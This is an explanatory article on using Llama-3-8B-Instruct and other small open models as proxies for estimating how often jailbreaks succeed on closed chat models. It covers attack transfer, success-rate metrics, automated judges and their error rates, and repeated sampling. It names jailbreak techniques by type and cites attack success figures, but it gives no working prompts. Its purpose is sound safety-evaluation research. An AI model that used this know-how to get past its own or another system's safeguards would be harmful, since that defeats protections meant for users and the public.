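# Using a small safety-aligned open model to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed on closed models

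## What it means to estimate one model's jailbreak rate on another

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then put it through a second phase, post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training includes safety training. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes the two usual methods: fine-tuning on example answers, and preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. A model that has gone through safety training is called safety-aligned. It usually refuses requests for help with a serious crime, either outright or with an evasive reply that contains nothing useful.

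A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-aligned model to give harmful help it would otherwise withhold. It might wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a language with little text online, or append a string of odd-looking characters. To compare models or attacks, researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which a judge finds that the jailbreak worked. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common version of ASR is a fraction of requests rather than responses, because a request counts as a success if the judge marks any one of the permitted responses to it as a success. The ASR therefore depends on the judge and the number of attempts as well as on the model.

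Many widely used models are proprietary, and outsiders can only send them text and read their replies. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack black-box when the attacker has at most this kind of access and knows little or nothing about how the developer trained the system, and white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. To estimate how often jailbreaks succeed on a black-box model (the target), researchers often test them on another model (the proxy) instead. A common choice is a small open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. One example is Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights.

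The reasons are mostly practical, since thorough testing takes a lot of computation and many prompts. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six automated attacks on 33 open models with 300 harmful requests. They sent each model 727 versions of each request, and testing all the versions of one request took an average of 1,731 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. Each model therefore required about 144 hours of processor time and 218,000 prompts. If a tester did the same with a commercial service, they would have to pay for all 218,000 prompts, the provider would have them in its logs, and the tester might lose the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, prohibits jailbreaking its models without prior authorization, and the company may warn users it suspects of a violation, or limit or end their access.

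Experiments on an open model are also easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays unchanged, while a provider can change a hosted one at any time. Angell and colleagues cite evidence that two versions of GPT-4 gave varying responses even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. An open model also lets a researcher examine the internal numbers behind a refusal, which a closed model's users can't see.

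These are all reasons to want a proxy. None of them is evidence that the proxy behaves like the target.

### Where the practice comes from

Proxy testing began with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input, typically an image with small deliberate changes, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers noticed early on that an image altered to fool one neural network often fooled a second one, even when the second had learned from different images. This effect is called transfer. NIST describes the method that grew out of it, which is to train a substitute model, build attacks on it with full access to its internals, and then try them on the target.

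*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) measured transfer on pictures of handwritten digits and found that the rate depended heavily on the pair of models. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between two logistic regression models (simple statistical classifiers), but as few as 49% transferred between two deep neural networks. When the examples came from a different type of model, a decision tree mislabelled between 47% and 89% of them, depending on the source model, and a deep neural network mislabelled between 0.8% and 38%. Papernot and his colleagues also used a substitute built from only 800 queries to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96% and 89% of the altered inputs respectively. A similar, earlier attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reached 84% on a classifier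 hosted by MetaMind.

The researchers had trained those substitutes to imitate the target, using the target's own answers. This gave them an advantage over an open chat model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is not an imitation of any particular closed model. An attacker can also use any substitute whose examples often transfer and ignore the examples that don't, but someone estimating an ASR has to account for every prompt, including those that fail on the proxy and work on the target.

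Early research on image classifiers also identified conditions under which attacks transfer less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that images made to produce any wrong label transferred fairly easily, but images made to produce one chosen label seldom produced that label on another model. A jailbreak arguably resembles the harder case, since it should count as a success only if the response contains the help the user asked for. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks transferred less well between networks trained to withstand attack than between ordinary ones. Safety training is a different procedure, so this is only an analogy, but it gives some reason to expect that the jailbreak rate on one hardened chat model will be a poorer guide to the rate on another.

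### Three predictions a proxy might make

The target's ASR must be defined before anyone can predict it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds. That probability has a definite value only once somebody has fixed which harmful requests matter, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack (the number of attempts, the system's settings, and the model on which the attacker built the prompts). They liken loose ASR comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers could be accurate and the comparison would still be worthless. A proxy's ASR can mislead in the same way. If the proxy gets 25 tries at each request and the target gets one, the two ASRs estimate different quantities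 even if the models are identical.

A proxy could predict whether a given prompt works on the target, which of several prompts works best there, or the target's overall ASR. A tester limited to fifty queries on a closed model wants a ranking, so they can try the most promising prompts. Someone publishing a figure for how safe the closed model is needs the overall ASR.

A proxy that ranks prompts correctly may still give the wrong average success rate, and vice versa. Suppose three prompts succeed on the target in 1%, 2% and 5% of attempts, and on the proxy in 30%, 50% and 90%. The proxy ranks the prompts perfectly, but its average success rate is 57%, while the target's is under 3%. If the same prompts instead succeeded on the proxy in 5%, 2% and 1% of attempts, its average would match the target's exactly, but its ranking would be backwards.

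A proxy can predict most individual outcomes correctly and still get the overall ASR wrong. If the target's ASR is 2%, a proxy that refuses every prompt predicts 98% of the outcomes correctly, but it gives no ranking of the prompts and puts the ASR at zero. Perfect predictions would give the exact ASR for that set of prompts. Imperfect predictions don't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the errors may all be in the same direction.

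### A worked example with 1,000 prompts

In a larger hypothetical case, a tester sends 1,000 prompts, once each, to a proxy and a target, and a judge that never errs marks each response.

| | Works on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works on proxy** | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| **Fails on proxy** | 20 | 680 | 700 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The proxy's attack success rate is 30% and the target's is 12%. A tester who had only the proxy's result and reported it as an estimate for the target would overstate the target's rate by a factor of 2.5.

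The models agree on 780 prompts, the 100 that work on both and the 680 that fail on both, so raw agreement is 78%. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of prompts that jailbreak the target that also jailbreak the proxy, which is 100 out of 120, or 83%. Precision is the share of prompts that jailbreak the proxy that also jailbreak the target, which is 100 out of 300, or 33%. Studies of transfer usually report precision, because they start from prompts that succeeded on one model and count how many succeed on another. A transfer rate therefore leaves out the 20 prompts that work only on the target.

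The proxy is useful here for deciding which prompts to try first. A prompt that works on it has a 33% chance of working on the target, compared with about 3% (20 in 700) for a prompt that fails on it. But failure on the proxy is a weak guarantee that a particular prompt is harmless, since one in six of the prompts that work on the target fails on the proxy.

Why does 78% agreement flatter the proxy? Because most prompts fail on both models, and two models can agree about that without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement, subtracts the agreement that luck alone would produce. If the outcomes on the two models were unrelated, both would succeed on 0.30 × 0.12 = 3.6% of prompts and both would fail on 0.70 × 0.88 = 61.6%. Together that makes 65.2% agreement for free. Kappa is the gain over this figure, divided by the largest gain possible:

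κ = (0.780 − 0.652) / (1 − 0.652) = 0.128 / 0.348 ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance, so 0.37 is a real but modest relationship. A proxy that refuses everything would agree with the target on 88% of these prompts, ten percentage points more than the actual proxy, but it would have a kappa of zero because it would miss all 120 failures.

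Kappa is lowered both when a proxy fails on the wrong prompts and when its overall rate is wrong, and it does not separate the two. Suppose the proxy had been jailbroken by all 120 prompts that jailbroke the target, and still by 300 prompts in total. Agreement would rise to 82%, but kappa would rise only to 0.48, the highest value possible with ASRs of 30% and 12%. A low kappa may therefore come from a proxy that orders prompts quite well but is too easy to jailbreak.

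For the 1,000 prompts in the table, the proxy gives a fairly good ranking but an ASR that is two and a half times too high. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Angell and colleagues use it to check how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. In the worked example, the only score available is whether the prompt worked on the proxy, and counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. The proxy lacks calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. A modest number of queries to the target can sometimes correct this.

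Conversely, the small model can estimate the overall ASR perfectly while failing to predict which prompts work. Suppose two models each have an ASR of 12% on 1,000 prompts. The same 120 prompts may work on both, or the 120 that work on one may all fail on the other. In the second case, every alarm is false and recall is zero. Telling the two cases apart requires results for each prompt on both models.

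### Another model, or a cheaper test

In this literature, "proxy" can refer to a proxy model, which is another model given the same test in the target's place, or a proxy test, which is given to the target itself but needs fewer resources to run. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Beyer and colleagues studied whether a quick proxy test on a model predicts the result of a much slower test on that same model. The slow test was the full set of six attacks, and a request counted as a success if any of its 727 versions worked on the model. One of the quick tests was the direct request, which sends the harmful request undisguised and judges a single response. With batching, this takes about a second per request, compared with 1,731 seconds for the full set.

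Direct requests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full attack set. Across six families of models, the two orders had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The success rates themselves were very different. Direct requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models so weak that the full set broke them on nearly every request. Treating the direct-request rate as the jailbreak rate would therefore have made many vulnerable models look safe. The ranking also needs enough requests, about 50 or more in their data, because with fewer a sturdy model may show no successes and then cannot be told apart from a sturdier one.

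Beyer and colleagues ranked models from most to least robust, not prompts. A correlation of 0.94 between two tests of the same model also doesn't show how closely one model resembles another, which a tester with a small open model and a closed target needs to know. That tester may well take two shortcuts at once, sending direct requests to the open model and inferring how the closed one would hold up under a full set of attacks. This assumes that results on direct requests predict results under the full set of attacks, and that the open model's results predict the closed model's. Beyer and colleagues tested the first assumption on open models, mostly below ten billion parameters, that were small enough for them to run both tests.

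## Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a candidate stand-in

Meta released Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 18 April 2024 as one of four models. They come in two sizes, with eight billion or seventy billion parameters (weights). Each size has a pretrained version, which continues whatever text it receives, and an Instruct version, which Meta trained further to work as a chat assistant. A pretrained model would be a poor stand-in for a commercial assistant because it has had no safety training for a jailbreak to get around.

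According to Meta's model card, the description that comes with the download, the model reads and writes only text and is intended for use in English. It can take in about 8,000 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and its pretraining text ends in March 2023. Its hardware needs are modest. Meta's sample code loads each weight as a two-byte number, so the eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes of memory, and the prompt and reply need a little more. Meta (2024) reported in its launch announcement that the model runs about as efficiently as the slightly smaller Llama 2 7B, partly because it splits the same text into up to 15% fewer tokens.

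Meta lets users copy, modify and build on the model for free, but they may not use its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama 3 family. This restriction could affect a tester who wants to train another language model on the responses, for instance as a judge, but not one who only counts refusals. Meta's use policy also prohibits generating malicious code, helping with weapons and many other harms. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it doesn't prohibit jailbreaking itself, but it doesn't explicitly exempt safety research.

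### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

In July 2024 Meta released a successor, Llama 3.1, and published a technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Every result in the paper is for Llama 3.1, which the paper calls "Llama 3" for brevity. Its safety figures for "Llama 3 8B" therefore apply to Llama 3.1 8B, not to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama 3.1 also has a separate licence, dated 23 July 2024, which appears on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) page.

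| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 18 April 2024 | 23 July 2024 |
| **Longest input** | About 8,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
| **Languages** | English | At least eight |
| **Post-training methods Meta lists** | Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO | Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO |
| **Published violation and false-refusal rates** | None | Charts, mainly for the 405-billion-parameter model |

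Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. PPO and DPO are two forms of preference optimization. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training continues on the best ones. For the April models, Meta used public instruction datasets and more than ten million human-annotated examples. Human experts and automated tools also attacked the models before release, and Meta used the findings in the safety fine-tuning.

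Only the July paper describes the safety training step by step. Meta first removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal information from the pretraining data. For supervised fine-tuning, it combined adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out a harmful answer, with "borderline" prompts, which look suspicious but have a safe answer, such as a request for ways to steal the spotlight from a friend. The borderline prompts keep the model from learning to refuse everything that sounds bad. Meta used both kinds again in DPO. The April model probably went through similar training.

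During this work, Meta tracked the violation rate, which is how often a response breaks a safety policy, and the false-refusal rate, which is how often the model refuses a harmless prompt. A developer needs both because a model that refuses every prompt never breaks the policy but is useless. The published results mostly cover the 405-billion-parameter model. They come from internal test sets of over 4,000 prompts per language or capability. Meta didn't name the competitors in its comparisons because outsiders can't rerun these tests.

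Meta gives neither a violation rate nor a false refusal rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the model card, it claims only that the model is much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless prompts. Anyone who wants the model's jailbreak success rate has to measure it or find someone else's measurement. A violation rate would be a weak substitute anyway, because Meta's adversarial prompts range from plain harmful questions to sophisticated jailbreaks, and a single average would not show how often the jailbreaks succeed.

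According to the Llama 3.1 findings, the 8B models needed a larger share of safety examples in their training than the 70B models to become comparably safe, and the larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. These models came from one developer and had the same safety policy and nearly the same training procedure. If size alone changes which prompts a model refuses, an 8B stand-in and a much larger closed model from another company could easily refuse different ones.

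### The case for using it

One advantage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct is that it refuses most direct harmful requests. When a disguised prompt succeeds, the disguise has therefore usually turned a refusal into an answer, which is the event the tester wants to study. A tester could learn nothing about disguises from an open model that answered nearly every harmful question, because the prompts would work with or without them.

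It is also cheap, since a tester can send it tens of thousands of prompts for the price of the electricity.

Many researchers have used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a new tester can check a setup against published results before trusting it. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, has counted about 1.5 million downloads of the pretrained 8B version in a single month. Researchers have also built versions of the Instruct model with known defences, so a tester can see how a particular defence changes the results. Two years after the model's release, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still used Llama-3-8B as a source model in a benchmark of 13 attacks and five defences.

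The last reason, and the most important for estimation, is that the model may resemble the target. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) argued in *PAL* that attacks developed on open models would keep working on proprietary ones, for two reasons. First, open models have similar architectures, learn from datasets that mostly derive from the same public archive of web pages, and often start from the same base model. Second, developers train many of them on the output of proprietary models, because it is cheap and public datasets of people's conversations with commercial chatbots are easy to get. An open model might then pick up some of a closed model's behavior. Early substitutes for image classifiers worked well because researchers had trained them on the target's answers, and if this argument is right, the developers of open chat models have already done some of that training.

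### How well the reasons hold up

A model that refuses direct requests may still fail against stronger attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used adaptive search to raise the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0% to nearly 100%. Because the rate varies this much with the kind of attack and the level of effort, a tester has no single rate to carry over from the proxy to the target.

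The proxy's low cost lets a tester run many prompts, but this reduces only sampling error. After 100,000 prompts of one kind, the tester knows their success rate on the proxy to within about a third of a percentage point. Their success rate on the target could still be thirty points away, and running another 100,000 prompts on the proxy would not reveal that difference.

The model's popularity also has a drawback, because attackers have been able to practise on its weights since April 2024. A public collection of jailbreaks may therefore contain many prompts that people kept because they worked on this model or a close relative. On such a collection, the proxy would look easier to jailbreak than a target nobody had practised on.

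The argument from resemblance is harder to assess because parts of it are clearly true. Meta describes Llama 3 as a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models, with few changes from Llama and Llama 2. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, which very likely overlaps with a closed model's training data. These similarities are in architecture and pretraining data, but whether a model declines a given request depends heavily on its post-training, for which each developer writes its own policy and collects its own examples. Xu and colleagues note that defences based on fine-tuning must be done separately for each model. They also describe a class of attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to a model, such as gaps in its pretraining data or poor handling of some languages. Two models could have a lot in common and still differ in these respects,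 which is why Angell and colleagues measured the similarity between models instead of assuming it.

The point about training on proprietary output applies better to some other open models than to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Sitawarin and colleagues wrote before Llama 3 came out, and their examples of shared base models are Llama and Llama 2. Meta emphasizes human annotation in its description of the Llama 3 training data. The public instruction datasets it used may include some text from proprietary chatbots, but Meta doesn't name them. Any such text would be out of date by now, because it could only have come from chatbots that existed by April 2024, when Meta finished the model. A model trained on a chatbot's helpful answers also may not learn its refusals, because a dataset of useful conversations may contain few of them.

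Sitawarin and colleagues expected attack success to depend on how closely the proxy resembled the target, so they included an optional step that trains the proxy further on the target's own responses. A tester who uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct as downloaded skips that step.

### Thirty-three open models

The study by Beyer and colleagues offers a more direct check on the value of a common origin, although they designed it to compare quick tests with slow ones. A large part of their sample descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The appendix lists 24 published models, including two hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and twelve checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training) that the researchers made from it by further safety training. The total is 36, three more than the paper's headline count of 33.

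A response counted as harmful only if two separate classifiers flagged it. Besides the direct request, the researchers tried two other quick tests. In one, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it. The other, which requires access to the weights, was an attack on the model's internal representation of the prompt.

Across model families, these two tests ranked the models less well than direct requests did, with Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 against 0.94. Among the derivatives of Llama-3-8B, direct requests again ranked the models at least as well as the other two tests did. But the Pearson correlation between the direct-request rate and the rate under the full set of attacks was only 0.62, lower than for either of the other tests. A linear fit on the direct-request rates would therefore explain about 38% (0.62²) of the variation in the full-attack rates.

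A test can rank models well but predict their success rates poorly if most of its results are close to zero. Imagine five models whose success rates under the full attack are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and whose direct-request rates are 0%, 0%, 0.3%, 1% and 12%. The direct-request rates rank the models almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97, but the linear correlation is only 0.75 because the first four rates are bunched near zero and the fifth is far above them. A tester who saw a direct-request rate of 0% couldn't tell whether the full-attack rate was 10% or 30%. Beyer and colleagues give much the same explanation for their own data, in which several Llama-3-8B derivatives had direct-request rates close to zero, leaving little variation for a linear fit.

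For a tester who wants to use Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a proxy, the variation in jailbreak rates among its derivatives matters more than either correlation. The researchers applied a form of safety training called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, and compared checkpoints after between 1 and 300 training steps. The checkpoints shared an architecture, pretraining data and nearly all their post-training, but their jailbreak rates still changed as the training went on. The original model would have been an unreliable guide to the rates of its modified copies, even though it has far more in common with them than with any commercial system.

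Circuit breaking is designed to change a model's jailbreak rate, so its effect is weak evidence about the ordinary differences between two companies' chat models. But companies that sell closed models also train them to resist jailbreaks, each in its own way and with a strong incentive to do it well. Some of the differences between their models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct surely come from this training.

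Beyer and colleagues tested no proprietary model, so their study doesn't settle whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. Four of their six attacks also adjust the prompts to the model under test, so each model faced a partly different set. The results are most useful to a developer who has several versions of one model and wants to know which is most resistant to jailbreaks without running the full attack on all of them. Sending direct requests to a closed model might also show roughly where it would rank among the open ones, but that would extrapolate beyond the kind of system the study covers.

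### A 2024 model and the systems of late 2026

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is now far less capable than the closed models it would likely stand in for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of general capability. As of November 2026, its *Llama 3-8B* page lists a score of 109 for the model and 173 for the best model. Llama 3-8B ranked 17th of the 50 models Epoch tracked when it was released, and it now ranks 203rd of 240. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice science questions, it gets 26%, about what guessing would achieve, while the best model gets 97%.

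A jailbreak can fail on a weak model because the model doesn't understand the prompt. If a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle, for example, a small model may miss the request and reply with something irrelevant, which a judge correctly marks as a failure. A stronger model may solve the puzzle and answer. The proxy then makes the target look safer than it is, because the proxy resisted through lack of ability and not through safety training. Meta's testers saw a version of this with Llama 3.1, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Some prompts that used slang or cultural references seemed at first to produce a violation, but the testers then noticed that the model hadn't understood the reference well enough to write anything truly harmful.

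The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a stronger model may recognize a disguised harmful request that a small one misses, just as Meta's larger models were better at separating adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Since both effects are plausible, a tester can't correct for the proxy's weakness by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction. The right correction probably depends on the type of attack.

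Some attacks can't run on the proxy because it accepts no images and no prompts longer than about 8,000 tokens. The length limit rules out long versions of the attack that fills a prompt with many examples of a chatbot misbehaving. Meta specifically trained Llama 3.1 to resist that attack. Meta tested the April models only in English, and it later found with Llama 3.1 that safety training in English doesn't readily carry over to other languages. A tester who wants estimates for a multilingual target would be using the proxy in languages where Meta didn't design it to be safe.

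Finally, a downloaded copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs without the filters that a commercial service may place around its model. Meta reports, for example, that adding Llama Guard 3, its separate safety classifier, to both the inputs and outputs of the largest Llama 3.1 model cut violations in English by 86% and roughly doubled false refusals.

### Newer candidates

A newer proxy would address the age problem, and some researchers have moved on to Alibaba's Qwen models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tuned prompts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tried them on 45 other models, including closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the prompts transferred, but transfer was lowest to the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the researchers warn that prompts can fit the source model too closely. If that pattern is general, a small open proxy will overstate the jailbreak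 rate most for some of the targets that testers can't examine in any other way. Qwen2.5 is also only a few months newer than Llama 3, having been released in September 2024. Wu and colleagues used a single proxy for all their transfer tests, so their results can't settle whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a better proxy than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Qwen3-8B, a more recent proxy, can give high transfer rates with the right prompts. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), prompts from seven attack methods, all tuned on Qwen3-8B, succeeded between 2.0% and 64.0% of the time on OpenAI's o4-mini and between 2.7% and 71.3% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The proxy and the targets were the same throughout, so the attack method alone changed the success rate by more than 60 percentage points on each target. Saying that Qwen3-8B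 predicts o4-mini well or badly therefore makes little sense without naming the kind of prompt.

Choosing a proxy that suits the target may help more than choosing the newest one. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports that, for models that handle both images and text, attacks transferred better when the researchers matched each closed model with an open one they expected to resemble it than when they paired models at random. This is only indirect evidence for text models, but it suggests that using one popular small model for every target is a matter of convenience, and that someone studying Google's Gemini, for example, should at least try one of Google's open Gemma models alongside Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

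## Measuring success the same way on both models

Even a well-chosen proxy can seem to disagree with its target if the tester measures success differently on the two models, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. The choice of judge alone can make a proxy look accurate or inaccurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses with three judges. One method, in which a second model repeatedly refines the prompt, had an ASR of 88% on Llama 2-7B and 96% on Vicuna-7B when success meant only that the response contained no refusal phrase. When a language model graded how specific and convincing the responses were, the rates were 8% and 34%. As a proxy for Vicuna, Llama 2 would therefore give a nearly correct estimate under the first judge and one about four times too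 low under the second.

### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and any response that contains none of them counts as a success. This method takes almost no compute and gives the same answer each time it scores a response, but it only checks whether the model refused using a listed phrase. A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often according to a fixed list of harms. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written scoring instructions. It may answer yes or no, or give a grade. If it gives a grade, the tester must choose the grade at which a response counts as a success.

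*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To judge whether attacks succeeded, 39 of the papers used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges and 14 used phrase lists; some used more than one. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none.

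*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine automated judges with human raters. Five people rated responses from harmless (0) to fully jailbroken (1), producing 1,361 usable ratings, and the judges scored the same responses. On average, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 too high and OpenAI's moderation classifier scored them 0.16 too low. The HarmBench classifier and the paper's own graded judge were both within about 0.01 of the human average. The type of judge is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, since one classifier did about as well as the best graded judge and another did badly.

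Which judge is stricter also depends on the attack. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little text online had an ASR of 96% with phrase matching, 63% with a classifier and 3% with the graded judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. But for an attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario, the ASR was 0% with the classifier and 37% with the graded judge. The researchers had no independent human labels for these responses, so they couldn't say how often each judge was wrong.

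Wan and colleagues tested eight judges on the same set of responses from Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to an attack that adds a tuned string to the request. By these labels, the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, with 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look more dangerous.

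HarmBench missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human annotator labelled as successes, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI's classifier receives only the response, not the request, and flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not labelled as successes. Phrase matching identified 32 of those 34 as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. A model that names what it is refusing to help with may therefore look worse than one that refuses in a few vague words. The exact rates are uncertain because the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and only one person labelled the responses. But if one of these models had been a proxy for the other, most of the apparent gap between them would have come from the judge.

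The cutoff on a graded judge also affects the measured ASR. One judge in the same study scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

### One sample or several

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Suppose a prompt succeeds on 10% of independent samples. The chance that ten samples all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at least one succeeds 65% of the time. In general, a prompt with success probability *p* works at least once in *K* samples with probability

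1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Studies differ in how many samples they take per prompt. Angell and colleagues score ten responses to each. A tester can't convert a one-sample rate into a ten-sample rate by putting the average ASR into the formula, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose two models both have an average single-sample ASR of 10% on 100 prompts. If every prompt succeeds on 10% of samples from the first model, about 65 prompts will work at least once in ten samples. If ten prompts always succeed on the second model and the other ninety never do, only ten will work, however many samples the tester takes.

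Chouldechova and colleagues found a version of this in Llama 2. As they increased the randomness of its output, the single-sample ASR stayed at around 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 samples rose. Many requests became slightly less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a published comparison in which one method had an ASR of 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while its rival had an ASR of 31% with only one response per request.

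Repeated sampling can produce successes without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests once without a disguise, the ASR was 0%. When they sent each one 100 times, at the software's default randomness, the share with at least one success was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the graded judge. An informal manual check gave about 42%. Some of the responses that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request, so much of the 100% was due to phrase-matching errors. The manual figure suggests that much of the rise was real, though the researchers treat this as a hypothesis.

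A judge that is accurate enough for single responses can be too inaccurate for best-of-50 rates, because its errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The ASR it reports is, on average,

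reported ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

Take a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and a model with a true ASR of 10%. The judge catches 9 of the 10 successes in every 100 responses and wrongly flags 4.5 of the 90 failures, so it reports 13.5%. A third of its successes are false. A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true ASR:

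true ASR = (reported ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

Correcting a model's ASR requires the judge's error rates on that model. Suppose the target's true ASR is also 10%, but the judge catches only 75% of its successes and wrongly flags 1% of its failures, perhaps because the target writes longer and more careful answers. The target's reported ASR is then 8.4%, and the proxy looks 60% easier to jailbreak even though the two models are equally vulnerable. Correcting the target's rate with the proxy's error rates gives (0.084 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 4%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

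Equal accuracy on the two models doesn't prevent this. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. Its labels still give an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful help, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

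Published error rates for automated judges vary widely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a three-part automated judge's verdicts on 600 jailbreak attempts with labels from members of the research team. The judge counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. At those rates, a true ASR of 10% would be measured as 9.7%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but a true ASR of 50% would be measured as 39%. A proxy at 50% and a target at 10% would therefore seem closer together than they are, even if the judge had the same error rates on both models. The share of successes it missed also varied by subject, from 11% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology.

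The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, erred in the opposite direction. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 14%. On a target with a true ASR of 2%, a judge with those error rates would report 15%. False positives inflate ASR most on models that are seldom jailbroken, which probably include many of the closed models testers want to measure.

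Researchers usually estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of responses from each model, and the sample needs to be large. If people label 100 responses as failed jailbreaks and the judge flagged five of them as successes, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. A reported ASR of 13.5% could then correspond to a true ASR between 3% and 13%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

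### Willingness and usefulness

A small proxy may agree to help and then give a useless answer. Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark around this problem after trying to reproduce an earlier paper's result, an ASR of 43% on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When they repeated the attack, GPT-4 was willing to respond, but its responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

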